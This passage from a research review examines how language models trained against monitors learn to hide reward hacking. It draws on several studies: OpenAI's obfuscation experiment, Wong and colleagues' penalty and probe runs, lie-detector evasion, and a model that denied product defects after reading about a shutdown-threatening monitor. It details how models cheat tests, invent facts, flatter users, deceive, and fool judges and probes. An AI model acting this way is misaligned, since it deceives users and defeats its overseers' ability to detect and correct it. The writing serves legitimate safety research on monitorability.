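The experiment made concealment easier mainly because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. OpenAI states that the agent could cheat in this way only for that reason, since a monitor that also read the code changes would have had access to the altered test. Access to actions does not guarantee detection, though. On the frontier run, the monitor that read only actions missed 40% of the instances of two simple hacks, even though it had not been part of any agent's reward. Baker and colleagues did not train an agent against a monitor that read both reasoning and actions.

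The hacks were also simple. An agent needs little planning to change one test, so it loses little by leaving the plan out. More elaborate hacks, such as those the frontier model found, may require the model to write out the steps, which would make it harder to keep its reasoning looking innocent. The researchers expected this protection to weaken as models improve. Larger models do more computation for each word they write, so they can work out more without writing it down. With enough training pressure, a model might learn to reason in a form that a monitor cannot read. The experiment provides no evidence for or against these predictions.

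Although the penalty later failed, for the first quarter of training it produced a more capable agent that cheated no more, even compared with rejection. This supports the view that some training against monitors is worthwhile. OpenAI still advised developers against strong pressure on reasoning, and the paper calls the performance they may give up as a result a "monitorability tax".

The paper also shows only one agent of each kind, which is a further reason for caution, because chance can greatly affect the outcome of such training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* reports six runs with different random seeds, using monitors that measured how early in its reasoning a model settles on its final answer. Three runs ended with the model cheating in 9% to 16% of its attempts, and the other three with it cheating in 88% to 94%. Another run of OpenAI's penalised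 training might therefore have left a very different amount of cheating.

There is stronger evidence that such concealment occurs at all. OpenAI's models and training systems were closed to outsiders, but *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect on open models in two environments. One used basic programming problems that could be solved honestly, and the other used a task about finding the largest island, in which a model could earn reward only by hacking. Concealment appeared in both, so a lack of honest alternatives cannot be the whole explanation.

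The reproduction also offers some evidence on whether such an agent has a plan that it leaves out of its reasoning. The researchers applied probes at the points where the model was writing its reasoning, and these still detected most of the hacking after the written reasoning had stopped revealing it. Information about the hack was thus present inside the model before it gave its answer, which fits an unwritten plan better than a last-minute habit. This evidence is not conclusive, since a probe can pick up a feature of the problem that merely tends to accompany hacking. Because the penalty applied to the written text, the result also does not establish that probes would keep working if developers penalised what the probes detect.

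### Fixing only the bugs that a monitor finds

During the frontier run, staff used the monitor's flags only to decide which training environments to investigate and repair. Baker and colleagues worry that even this puts weak pressure of the same kind on the model's reasoning. Staff fix the bugs behind the hacks that the monitor flags but not those behind the hacks it misses, so undetected hacks keep earning reward and further training may gradually reinforce them. The researchers describe the pressure as very small and had found no evidence of an effect.

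The pressure is weaker than a penalty's partly because a repair stops the hack from working whether or not the model announces it. Silence helps the model only if it keeps the staff from learning about the hack at all.

This is difficult if the monitor's misses are due to chance. Suppose the monitor catches a certain hack only 5% of the time and the model uses it 100 times. The probability that the monitor never flags it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and one flag can be enough if someone reads it and traces the bug. The hacks most likely to survive are therefore those the monitor misses nearly every time and rare ones that give it few chances. Over a long run of repairs, those hacks could come to make up most of the remaining cheating. A low rate of flags would then be weak evidence that the model had stopped cheating, even though nobody had ever penalised its reasoning.

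### The rat bounty in Hanoi

Baker and colleagues also compare reward hacking with behaviour in human institutions, citing work on audits of British universities, year-end government spending and teaching to the test. They retell a story from colonial Hanoi, where in 1902 the authorities paid residents for every rat tail they handed in. People began to farm rats for their tails, and according to the paper the city ended up with more rats than before. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models are unlikely to stop reward hacking on their own, since people do it too.

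The historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from French colonial archives, describes it in an interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Rats had infested the new sewers of the French quarter, and officials feared that they would spread plague. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, so the city offered its bounty to everyone. The official count of dead rats rose from a few hundred a day in April to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once exceeded 20,000. After three months, officials discovered that people were cutting off tails and releasing the rats to breed, and that smugglers were bringing in rodents from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. Vann does not say in the interview that Hanoi ended up with more rats, so the paper's claim that it did needs other support.

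The story is a good parallel for reward hacking in general. The officials wanted fewer rats and paid for tails, much as a developer wants working code and rewards passed tests. It is a poorer parallel for training against a monitor, because the bounty did not depend on anyone inspecting how the hunters got their tails. In Vann's account, it also lacks the third link of a control spiral. The authorities came to rely on quarantining the sick and burning their belongings instead of adding checks to the bounty. They found these measures more effective, but the residents hated them. Gouldner's and Crozier's cases, which the paper does not cite, are closer to a spiral because managers responded to the failure of rules with more rules.

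OpenAI's experiment covers only the first two links. The researchers penalised what they could observe, the agent's written reasoning, and the agent learned to satisfy the monitor while continuing to cheat. They did not train the agent against a stronger monitor or with a heavier penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether tighter control would have made the hidden cheating worse.

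## What heavier penalties and better monitors did in a 2026 study

Wong and colleagues varied the penalties and monitors across 670 training runs to test the effects of tighter control. Stronger monitoring usually reduced cheating, but it also tended to make the monitors less reliable. Under the heaviest penalties, some models stopped producing useful answers.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

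Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, so their monitors judged its outputs or internal activity rather than a chain of thought, which the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment judged. Wong and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

The main task was the programming problems described earlier, in which the model could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named that function but did not suggest replacing it, and nobody had trained the model to cheat beforehand. All ten unmonitored runs still ended in reward hacking, meaning cheats outnumbered correct solutions.

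In a medical task, the model answered patients' questions, each of which included a leading question. Half of the leading questions suggested a wrong diagnosis. An answer scored 1 point if it agreed with a physician's answer and half a point if it gave the wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. The model learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer scored twice as much.

The last task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The model earned points for the number of facts, the share that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia, and the quality of the writing. The researchers created a loophole by giving the number of facts double weight, and the model began to invent facts.

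One monitor was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which scored each answer for signs of reward hacking and was about sixty times larger than the model whose answers it scored. Its instructions described the task and reward hacking in general but not the loophole. The other was a probe, based on a design from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed, whereas a judge has to process the whole text again. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on examples of deception unrelated to these programming problems. On a test set of programs, the judge caught 67% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the rest, while the probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged 10%.

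In the programming task, a flag normally carried a 3-point penalty, equal to the reward for passing the tests. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Runs with the judge left the model only slightly better at honest programming than before training, and runs with the probe left it slightly worse.

### When cheating still pays

Before any penalty, a program that passes the tests earns 3.5 points in all, and one that only compiles earns 0.5. Suppose the monitor errs at random and misjudges 10% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts. A cheat then earns on average

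3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

By the time cheating took off, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work pays better here, and training should favour it. But a cheat in a blind spot earns 3.5 points whatever the penalty.

The same reasoning works for other monitors and penalties. If the model solves a share s of the problems honestly and a flag costs P points, honest work beats cheating by

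(recall − false positive rate) × P − 3 × (1 − s)

The second term is how much more reward cheating would bring than honest work if there were no monitor. The first term has to exceed it. A developer can therefore make up for a mediocre monitor with a heavier penalty, as long as the monitor's errors are random. The table assumes the model solves 35% of the problems.

| Monitor | Cheat, 3-point penalty | Honest attempt, 3-point penalty | Cheat, 6-point penalty | Honest attempt, 6-point penalty |
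|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.8 | 1.25 | −1.9 | 0.95 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.4 | 0.65 | −0.7 | −0.25 |
| Never flags this cheat, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

With the 70% monitor, doubling the penalty is enough to make honest work score higher than cheating. With the blind spot, it widens cheating's advantage from 2.25 to 2.55 points, because the extra penalty falls only on honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. The earlier four-attempt example did not show this effect because its monitor never flagged honest work. In theory, then, heavier penalties can make hidden cheating more attractive, although the effect is small and cheating already scored much higher.

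Averages also hide the incentive to cheat on the hardest problems. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points under the 90% monitor, while a cheat still earns 0.8.

### Random errors and blind spots

Researchers now study the difference between the rows of that table as a topic of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable reward checkers, defines an error as systematic when it depends on a property of the answer that a model can learn to produce or avoid, such as its format.

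In theory, random errors mainly slow learning down, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines how systematic errors can instead delay learning, halt it at a plateau or make it collapse. Reassuring results from simulated noise therefore call for caution. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, draws fresh random errors each time the model attempts a problem, and notes that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

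A monitor that penalises cheating also has a harder task than a checker that decides whether an answer is correct. Better-than-chance accuracy is not enough for the monitor, because it has to counteract a reward that already reinforces cheating.

Wong and colleagues compared their real monitors with simulated ones, which took the correct verdict on whether each attempt was a cheat and flipped it at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones at both suppressing cheating and letting the model learn to program. Yet before training, the judge had been 86% accurate and the probe 76%. By the arithmetic above, cheating should still be worthwhile under a 70% accurate monitor with a 3-point penalty, so the comparison probably reflects how badly the real monitors held up more than the merits of random noise.

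In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using labels that depended on a lie detector. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would score 2 − 3 × recall (the share of lies detected) on average, and the truth would score higher once recall passed one third. But models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers whenever recall was below about 75%, and in 8% when it was 95%. The models had evidently learned which lies the detector missed. They evaded it by changing their wording, because the detector always used the activity of the original model, which training could not alter.

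Cundy and Gleave also varied a common safeguard, a separate penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed lying towards zero, but with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. They doubt that a strong penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models now set it very low. Wong and colleagues set theirs at 0.001, while Cundy and Gleave's default was 0.1. This lower setting may be one reason why Wong and colleagues' monitors did so badly.

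### How the model evaded the judge and the probe

To find out what the judge was missing, the researchers had language models list features of the model's answers and test which ones were associated with the judge's mistakes. The researchers highlighted features that made a cheat look legitimate, such as explanatory text. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of cheats in unmonitored runs and 29% of cheats in runs with the judge.

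These features explain little of the judge's errors by themselves. Their correlations with those errors are mostly around 0.03, and the two most strongly correlated features did not become more common under the penalty. A larger change was the drop in remarks admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, which accompanied 42% of cheats in unmonitored runs but 6% under the judge's penalty. The judge was better at catching cheats that came with such remarks, so their decline closely fits the definition of obfuscation.

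The cheats that got past this judge also got past others. Over three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three judges that the model had never trained against fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The intervals around these figures are wide, and better judges or prompts might have done better. Even so, a developer who kept a second judge in reserve to check the first would have got much less independent evidence than from two judges whose errors were unrelated.

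A model can evade a probe in two ways. It can write cheats that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Its internal activity can also change so that the same text gets a lower score than it would have before training. They call the size of this change representation drift and measure it by running the same answer through the trained model and the original one. In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. Drift followed once cheating was already dominant, and it was concentrated around the layer that the probe read.

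The reproduction of OpenAI's experiment left open whether probes would keep working if developers penalised what they detect. In these runs, they did not. The reason is less certain, because drift is not necessarily an adaptation to the probe. The probe had learned to recognise deception, and a model that has been rewarded for thousands of cheats may no longer represent them internally as deceptive. The developer can't rely on the probe in either case, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

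### Less cheating and less reliable monitors

To compare how strongly different monitors affect training, the researchers used monitor reward dominance, which is the average size of the monitor's penalty divided by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 training steps. Suppose the model solves 20% of the problems, so its programs earn 1.1 points on average. If the monitor flags 10% of the programs and deducts 3 points for each, the average penalty is 0.3 and the dominance is roughly 0.27. Cheating had not yet emerged in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties in the study's measurements fell on honest work.

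A developer can raise dominance by making the penalty heavier, and the researchers tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. Other ways are to lower the threshold for a flag or to use a graded penalty that grows with the monitor's score, so that even mildly suspicious answers lose some points.

Settings with higher dominance had fewer runs that ended in reward hacking or useless output (r = −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties had no protective effect. The model learned to cheat and took the occasional loss, without first learning to evade the monitor. This is expected given the size of the rewards. If the probe's errors were random, a 1.5-point penalty would add about 0.6 points to the advantage of honesty, less than the roughly 2 points the model gains by exploiting the loophole.

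Higher dominance was also correlated with more drift away from the probe (r = −0.24, where a more negative drift means more evasion). The correlation is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. The judge's dominance varied too little to analyse in the same way, so the evidence for a trade-off comes from probes.

With the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. Typically, the monitor had been penalising most attempts at a problem, including many honest ones. A few pointless answers escaped the penalty and so scored above the group's average, and training made them more common until the model no longer tried to solve anything. The average penalty in this setting was close to the reward for a correct solution, so the reward carried little information about correctness. This kind of failure is easy to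 notice and was rare overall. It occurred in 12 of the 670 runs, two of which used a different scheme for rewarding partial solutions.

A less visible failure occurred in a run with a very sensitive probe. The model never began to cheat. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers at first, but almost none by the end of training. The probe had also become worse at detecting real cheating, though to a developer the run would have looked like a complete success. When the researchers tested the probe on a set of known cheats, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any cheating that began later.

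The fourth link of a control spiral mostly fails for the cheating itself in this study, because tighter control usually meant less cheating. But the monitor got worse, which could still matter for a developer choosing the next measure, since he would be relying on a monitor that his last measure had weakened. A heavier penalty is also not guaranteed to help. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much the same outcome at every penalty size when the monitor had a complete blind spot.

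### Dropping flagged attempts

If a developer drops a flagged attempt instead of penalising it, the attempt's reward doesn't count towards the group's average or affect the weights. In the example of four attempts at one problem, dropping the flagged cheat leaves an honest failure, an honest success and an unflagged cheat, with an average reward of two thirds of a point. The unflagged cheat ends up 0.33 above the average, compared with 0.5 with the penalty and 0.25 with no monitor. Dropping therefore adds less than a penalty does to the push towards cheats the monitor misses, but it doesn't discourage the cheats it removes.

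Wong and colleagues found no representation drift when they dropped the attempts that the probe flagged, but semantic evasion continued and some runs still ended in reward hacking. With the judge, dropping attempts worked no better than penalizing them.

Dropping hacks from training failed to prevent hacking even with a perfect monitor. The researchers removed every attempt that met their definition of a reward hack, but the model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. An attempt counted as a hack only if the model replaced the test function, passed its own tests and would have failed the real ones. An attempt that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count, so it stayed in training and earned full reward. Replacing the tests therefore spread along with correct solutions, much as following suggestions did in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. A penalty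 would at least have given the model some signal against replacing the tests.

This result depends on a narrow definition of cheating. A broader one might have prevented it, but developers rarely know in advance which harmless-looking habits lead to a cheat. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest combining dropping with a very sensitive monitor, which also removes many of the near misses but leaves fewer attempts to learn from.

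### Better judges, narrower probes and easier problems

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge to use. On the test set, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate. But the model solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Among the four judges compared, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1, which seemed to become more susceptible to misleading justifications in the code.

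A probe trained on the specific cheat worked much better than one trained on deception in general. The researchers built such a probe using outputs from three runs that had ended in reward hacking. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, the model didn't hack and its representations didn't drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the representations drifted as much as with the general probe. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to let a run end in reward hacking, build the probe and repeat the run with the same seed, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most real training.

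Easier problems reduced reward hacking with or without a monitor. On the standard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs did, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. This may be because, by the formula above, a cheat initially earns about 1.5 points more than the average honest attempt on the easier set, compared with 2.4 on the standard set, so training reinforces the first cheats less strongly. The researchers doubled the length of the runs on the easier set to check whether hacking was merely delayed, and the results barely changed.

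A developer cannot rely on easier problems alone, because a model has less to learn from problems it already solves. In this study, however, the loss in performance was small or absent. Among the runs that ended in hacking, those on the easier set scored about 4 percentage points higher on the common test.

### Medical advice and biographies

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging an attempt and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable model as the judge, and dropped attempts flagged by the probe instead of penalising them.

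In the medical task, the original probe had caught only 18% of sycophantic answers and had no effect. The improved probe reduced reward hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced reward hacking by 23.2 points with no loss in performance. Because of its lower threshold, however, the improved probe wrongly flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic answers in a test set, while catching 75% of the sycophantic ones. That may be tolerable for dropping attempts during training, but such a monitor would be of little use for blocking answers afterwards.

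On the biography task, the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, partly because it caught about 30% of the invented biographies that emerged during training, compared with 68% of those in the data it had learned from. The original judge had not helped, but the improved one reduced hacking by 86.2 points, enough to count as eliminating it under the researchers' definition.

That definition counts a biography as a hack if it is very detailed and less than 20% of its claims are correct. The biographies' average correctness recovered less fully. It was 23% before training, 11% after training with the loophole and no monitor, and 32% with the improved judge, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. So the judge stopped the extreme behaviour, but fixing the reward would have made the biographies considerably more accurate.

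In the study's earlier abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Wong and colleagues reported that the improved designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they say only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none eliminated it without some effect on performance.

These results all come from one small model, and a larger one might find subtler ways around a monitor. The researchers also acknowledge that better training data could have produced more robust probes. A more basic problem is that they built the loopholes themselves, so they could label every cheat, and they used that knowledge to choose the improved thresholds in the medical and biography tasks. A developer who hasn't yet discovered a loophole has no labelled cheats to use in choosing a threshold.

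## Concealment and grader-pleasing when no monitor is in the reward

A model's reasoning can stop revealing its misbehaviour even when no monitor affects the reward. This limits the comparison with bureaucracies, because self-reinforcing control starts with an existing control. It also limits what a ban on training against monitors could achieve, since the other causes would remain.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such losses. Training selects chains of thought for the high-scoring answers they lead to, so it has no particular tendency to preserve information that only a monitor needs.

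### How grading answers can change the reasoning

A grader that reads only final answers can still affect a model's reasoning. The same weights produce both, so an update that changes how the model writes its answers can also change how it reasons. Drori and colleagues describe this spillover in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

The way the algorithm assigns credit has a similar effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) describes a method that multiplies the update for every word of an attempt, in both the reasoning and the answer, by that attempt's advantage. If a certain kind of reasoning tends to come before low-scoring answers, training makes that reasoning rarer.

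Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in all eight attempts at a task, and the grader gives 1 point unless the final answer mentions the shortcut. In four attempts, the model discusses the shortcut in its reasoning, and in three of those it also mentions it in the answer. In the other four, its reasoning leaves out the shortcut, and only one answer mentions it. The first group averages 0.25 points and the second 0.75, so training favours reasoning that leaves out the shortcut, even though the grader never reads the reasoning.

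This pressure exists only if the grader penalizes something that open reasoning makes more likely. If the grader only checks whether the tests pass, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the model states its plan in its reasoning. That fits OpenAI's 2025 experiment, where the baseline agent was rewarded on tests alone and stated its plans more plainly as it cheated more.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also suggests that spillover is not inevitable. In a small training run where the grader could see the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader saw only the answers, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But this is a single pair of runs, and Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Hadida and colleagues in which grading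 outputs did lead to obfuscation, which carried over to new tasks.

A reward for brevity can make reasoning less informative too. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with shorter chains of thought. A judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. On a broader test of knowledge it fell less, from 3.96 to 3.87.

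These declines are modest, and a readability score doesn't measure the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor catches. But developers have a commercial reason to keep shortening the reasoning, because every word a model writes takes computation. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

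### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Yan and Hewitt studied misspecified rewards, which favour something other than what the instructions specify. They trained two copies of each of three open models on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the instructions and the other with a reward that contradicted them. They used no monitor during training. Afterwards, a monitor read the prompts and chains of thought, but not the answers, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

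| Task | What the misspecified reward favoured | Hack rate with correct reward | Hack rate with misspecified reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response from a Gemini model to the one from a Claude model | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

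The ranges cover the three models. The monitorability score resembles Guan and colleagues' measure, but it tests whether the monitor can tell which reward a copy was trained on, not which attempts were hacks. The average score was 0.17, below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. In the scoring task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the programming problems, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty program. It raised the average score by 0.12 compared with a weaker monitor, but caught no more hacks in the scoring task.

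The reasoning in the word-limit task contributed to the hack. When Yan and Hewitt gave that reasoning to the original model, which had never trained on the task, that model also often exceeded the limit. The reasoning listed many topics for the answer to cover, which leads to a long answer without any stated intention to write one.

Monitorability can be low even when the instructions do not explicitly contradict the reward. Yan and Hewitt repeated the word-limit training without mentioning a limit in the prompt. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23, although it rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for the model whose reasoning listed the most topics.

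These results look very different from those of OpenAI's baseline agent, whose monitor caught almost every cheat by the middle of training. The kind of cheating probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's agent had to find a test and change it, while a model can write too much or favour one company without planning anything. The rewards here were also unusually perverse, because a model that kept to the word limit earned nothing, whereas OpenAI's agent could earn its full reward honestly. The 18% recall is therefore better evidence about habits that need no planning than about reward hacking in general. Some of these habits are also easy to catch, since a word counter would flag every answer over the limit.

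In the programming results, Yan and Hewitt counted any program that passed some tests and failed others as a hack, even if the failure was an honest mistake. This explains why the copies with the correct reward "hacked" in 11–15% of attempts.

Most of these cases are not strictly obfuscation, because the models never showed the signs that a monitor relies on. They also lack the first step of a control spiral, since nobody had tried to control the hacks. So a developer who finds silent cheating after training against a monitor can't assume that the monitor caused it. The developer needs a comparison run without the penalty, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

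### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

Monitoring can also fail because nobody else can understand what the model writes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examined models that earn 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of D(P ‖ π)

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is large when the model gives a very low probability to things that people often write.

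Rewarding only correct answers provably permits unlimited drift in a model's reasoning. The reward ignores the reasoning, so a model could invent a private vocabulary without losing reward as long as its answers stayed correct. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, permits only finite drift because the examples are fixed.

Another theorem states that loosening any limit on drift would raise the maximum possible reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance. That conclusion is too strong, because their measure of drift also counts changes that leave the reasoning readable.

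For example, suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time. A model that answers it correctly 99% of the time has a divergence of at least

0.7 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.78

however clearly it writes. At 99.99% the minimum is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the errors vanish. A model can therefore drift simply by making fewer mistakes than people do.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model reasons as people do on a problem that people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce, which a monitor could easily read. Sullivan and Koller also concede that the theorems don't show how much drift practical training requires.

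Their experiments are better evidence of a real problem. Models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the task required reasoning that training could not simply draw out of the original model. Frontier training includes many such tasks. Models trained in separate runs, from the same starting model and on the same problems, developed different language, so a monitor trained on the same tasks might not be able to interpret the model it is checking.

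Earlier work suggests that keeping a model's reasoning readable can reduce its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty on mixing made the reasoning more readable but the model less capable. In a 2025 study by Jose, removing unreadable passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance, so the passages were evidently useful to the models.

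### A model that had only read about monitoring

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found in March 2026 that a model could learn from documents alone to hide its reasoning. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict invented articles and other texts written as though certain claims were true. Anwar and colleagues describe the experiment, which they reproduced with GPT-OSS-120B.

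The training had two stages. The first used documents that taught the model, which played a customer-support agent, to conceal product defects. The second used documents describing a monitor that read the agent's chain of thought and would have the agent shut down for reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and no reward depended on the model's own reasoning.

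Anwar and colleagues then tested the model on 200 new scenarios. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6% of attempts, refused to answer in 27.1% and disclosed it in 17.3%. The original model had disclosed the defect in 98.8% of attempts. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 39.5% of the denials, so about a third of all attempts involving a defect were undetected denials.

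Those figures do not isolate the effect of reading about the monitor, because they compare the original model with one that had gone through both stages. Isolating that effect requires comparing the final model with one that had learned to conceal defects but had not read about monitoring. The original model cannot substitute for that model because it almost never denied a defect. The evidence that the second stage made the reasoning less legible therefore comes more from the original experiment by Haskins and colleagues than from the reproduction.

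In one respect, the model in this experiment behaved more like an employee than the models in the reward experiments did. An employee who hears that managers have begun to read staff messages can change what he writes before anyone punishes him. This model likewise responded to a description of the monitor and the consequences of being caught. A model trained against a monitor has to make many attempts, some of which lose reward, before its behavior changes.

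The two cases are less alike in motive. Gouldner's workers and Crozier's officials had wages, customary freedoms or their own safety to protect, while the model may have had nothing comparable. It had learned from human writing, in which people who know they are being watched often hide what they are doing, and it may have continued that pattern. The researchers had also taught it to conceal defects. A more informative test would keep the monitor in the documents but remove the threat of shutdown. If the model was concealing defects because of the threat, it should then do so less.

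The practical lesson, whatever the motive, is that later models may learn about monitors during pretraining from the descriptions developers publish, even if the monitor is left out of the reward. However, the documents here were numerous and one-sided enough to instil a belief, while ordinary pretraining data contains many other accounts of how AI models behave.

### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

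Reward-seeking can make misbehaviour hard to detect without making the reasoning any less readable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in training. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should therefore give an even number, and answered 4.

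Such open reasoning is useful evidence but a poor measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. A model may also distrust claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on synthetic documents that stated opposite facts.

In one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy, graders wanted loops and users wanted comprehensions. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

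grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share of comprehensions when the user wants them

If the copies used comprehensions in 80% and 20% of cases, for example, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more salient to the model, or gave it a general preference for them, both copies would use them more and the effect would cancel out.

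The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The grader gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed small and fairly flat. This makes it unlikely that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone.

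Because a stylistic preference is harmless, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The early version of o3 behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed graders reward.

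To check the measure, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The one based on GPT-OSS-120B had a grader gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to be a less thorough reward hacker. Separately, models trained to flatter a particular authority had gaps in that authority's favour on short Python tasks.

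The measure thus appears to track something real, but the 33 points for the unmodified model suggest that siding with the grader is partly a normal result of today's training. The rise during training also comes from one run of one model, before the safety training a released model would receive. Højmark and colleagues mention related evidence from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone is weaker evidence, since a model may think about its grader and still do what the user wants.

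A reward-seeking model would be hard to correct by training against a monitor. The penalty might change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward, so it could still misbehave wherever it thinks nobody is grading. Its score on an alignment test would also be weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, because it would treat the test as another grader to satisfy.

### Why a reward-seeker is not Merton's official

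Merton's goal displacement clearly resembles reward-seeking. In both cases, people or models come to pursue a standard instead of the purpose it was meant to serve. Neither requires concealment, since the naturalisation officials who rejected Balchen broke no rule and the model that answered 4 was open about its reason.

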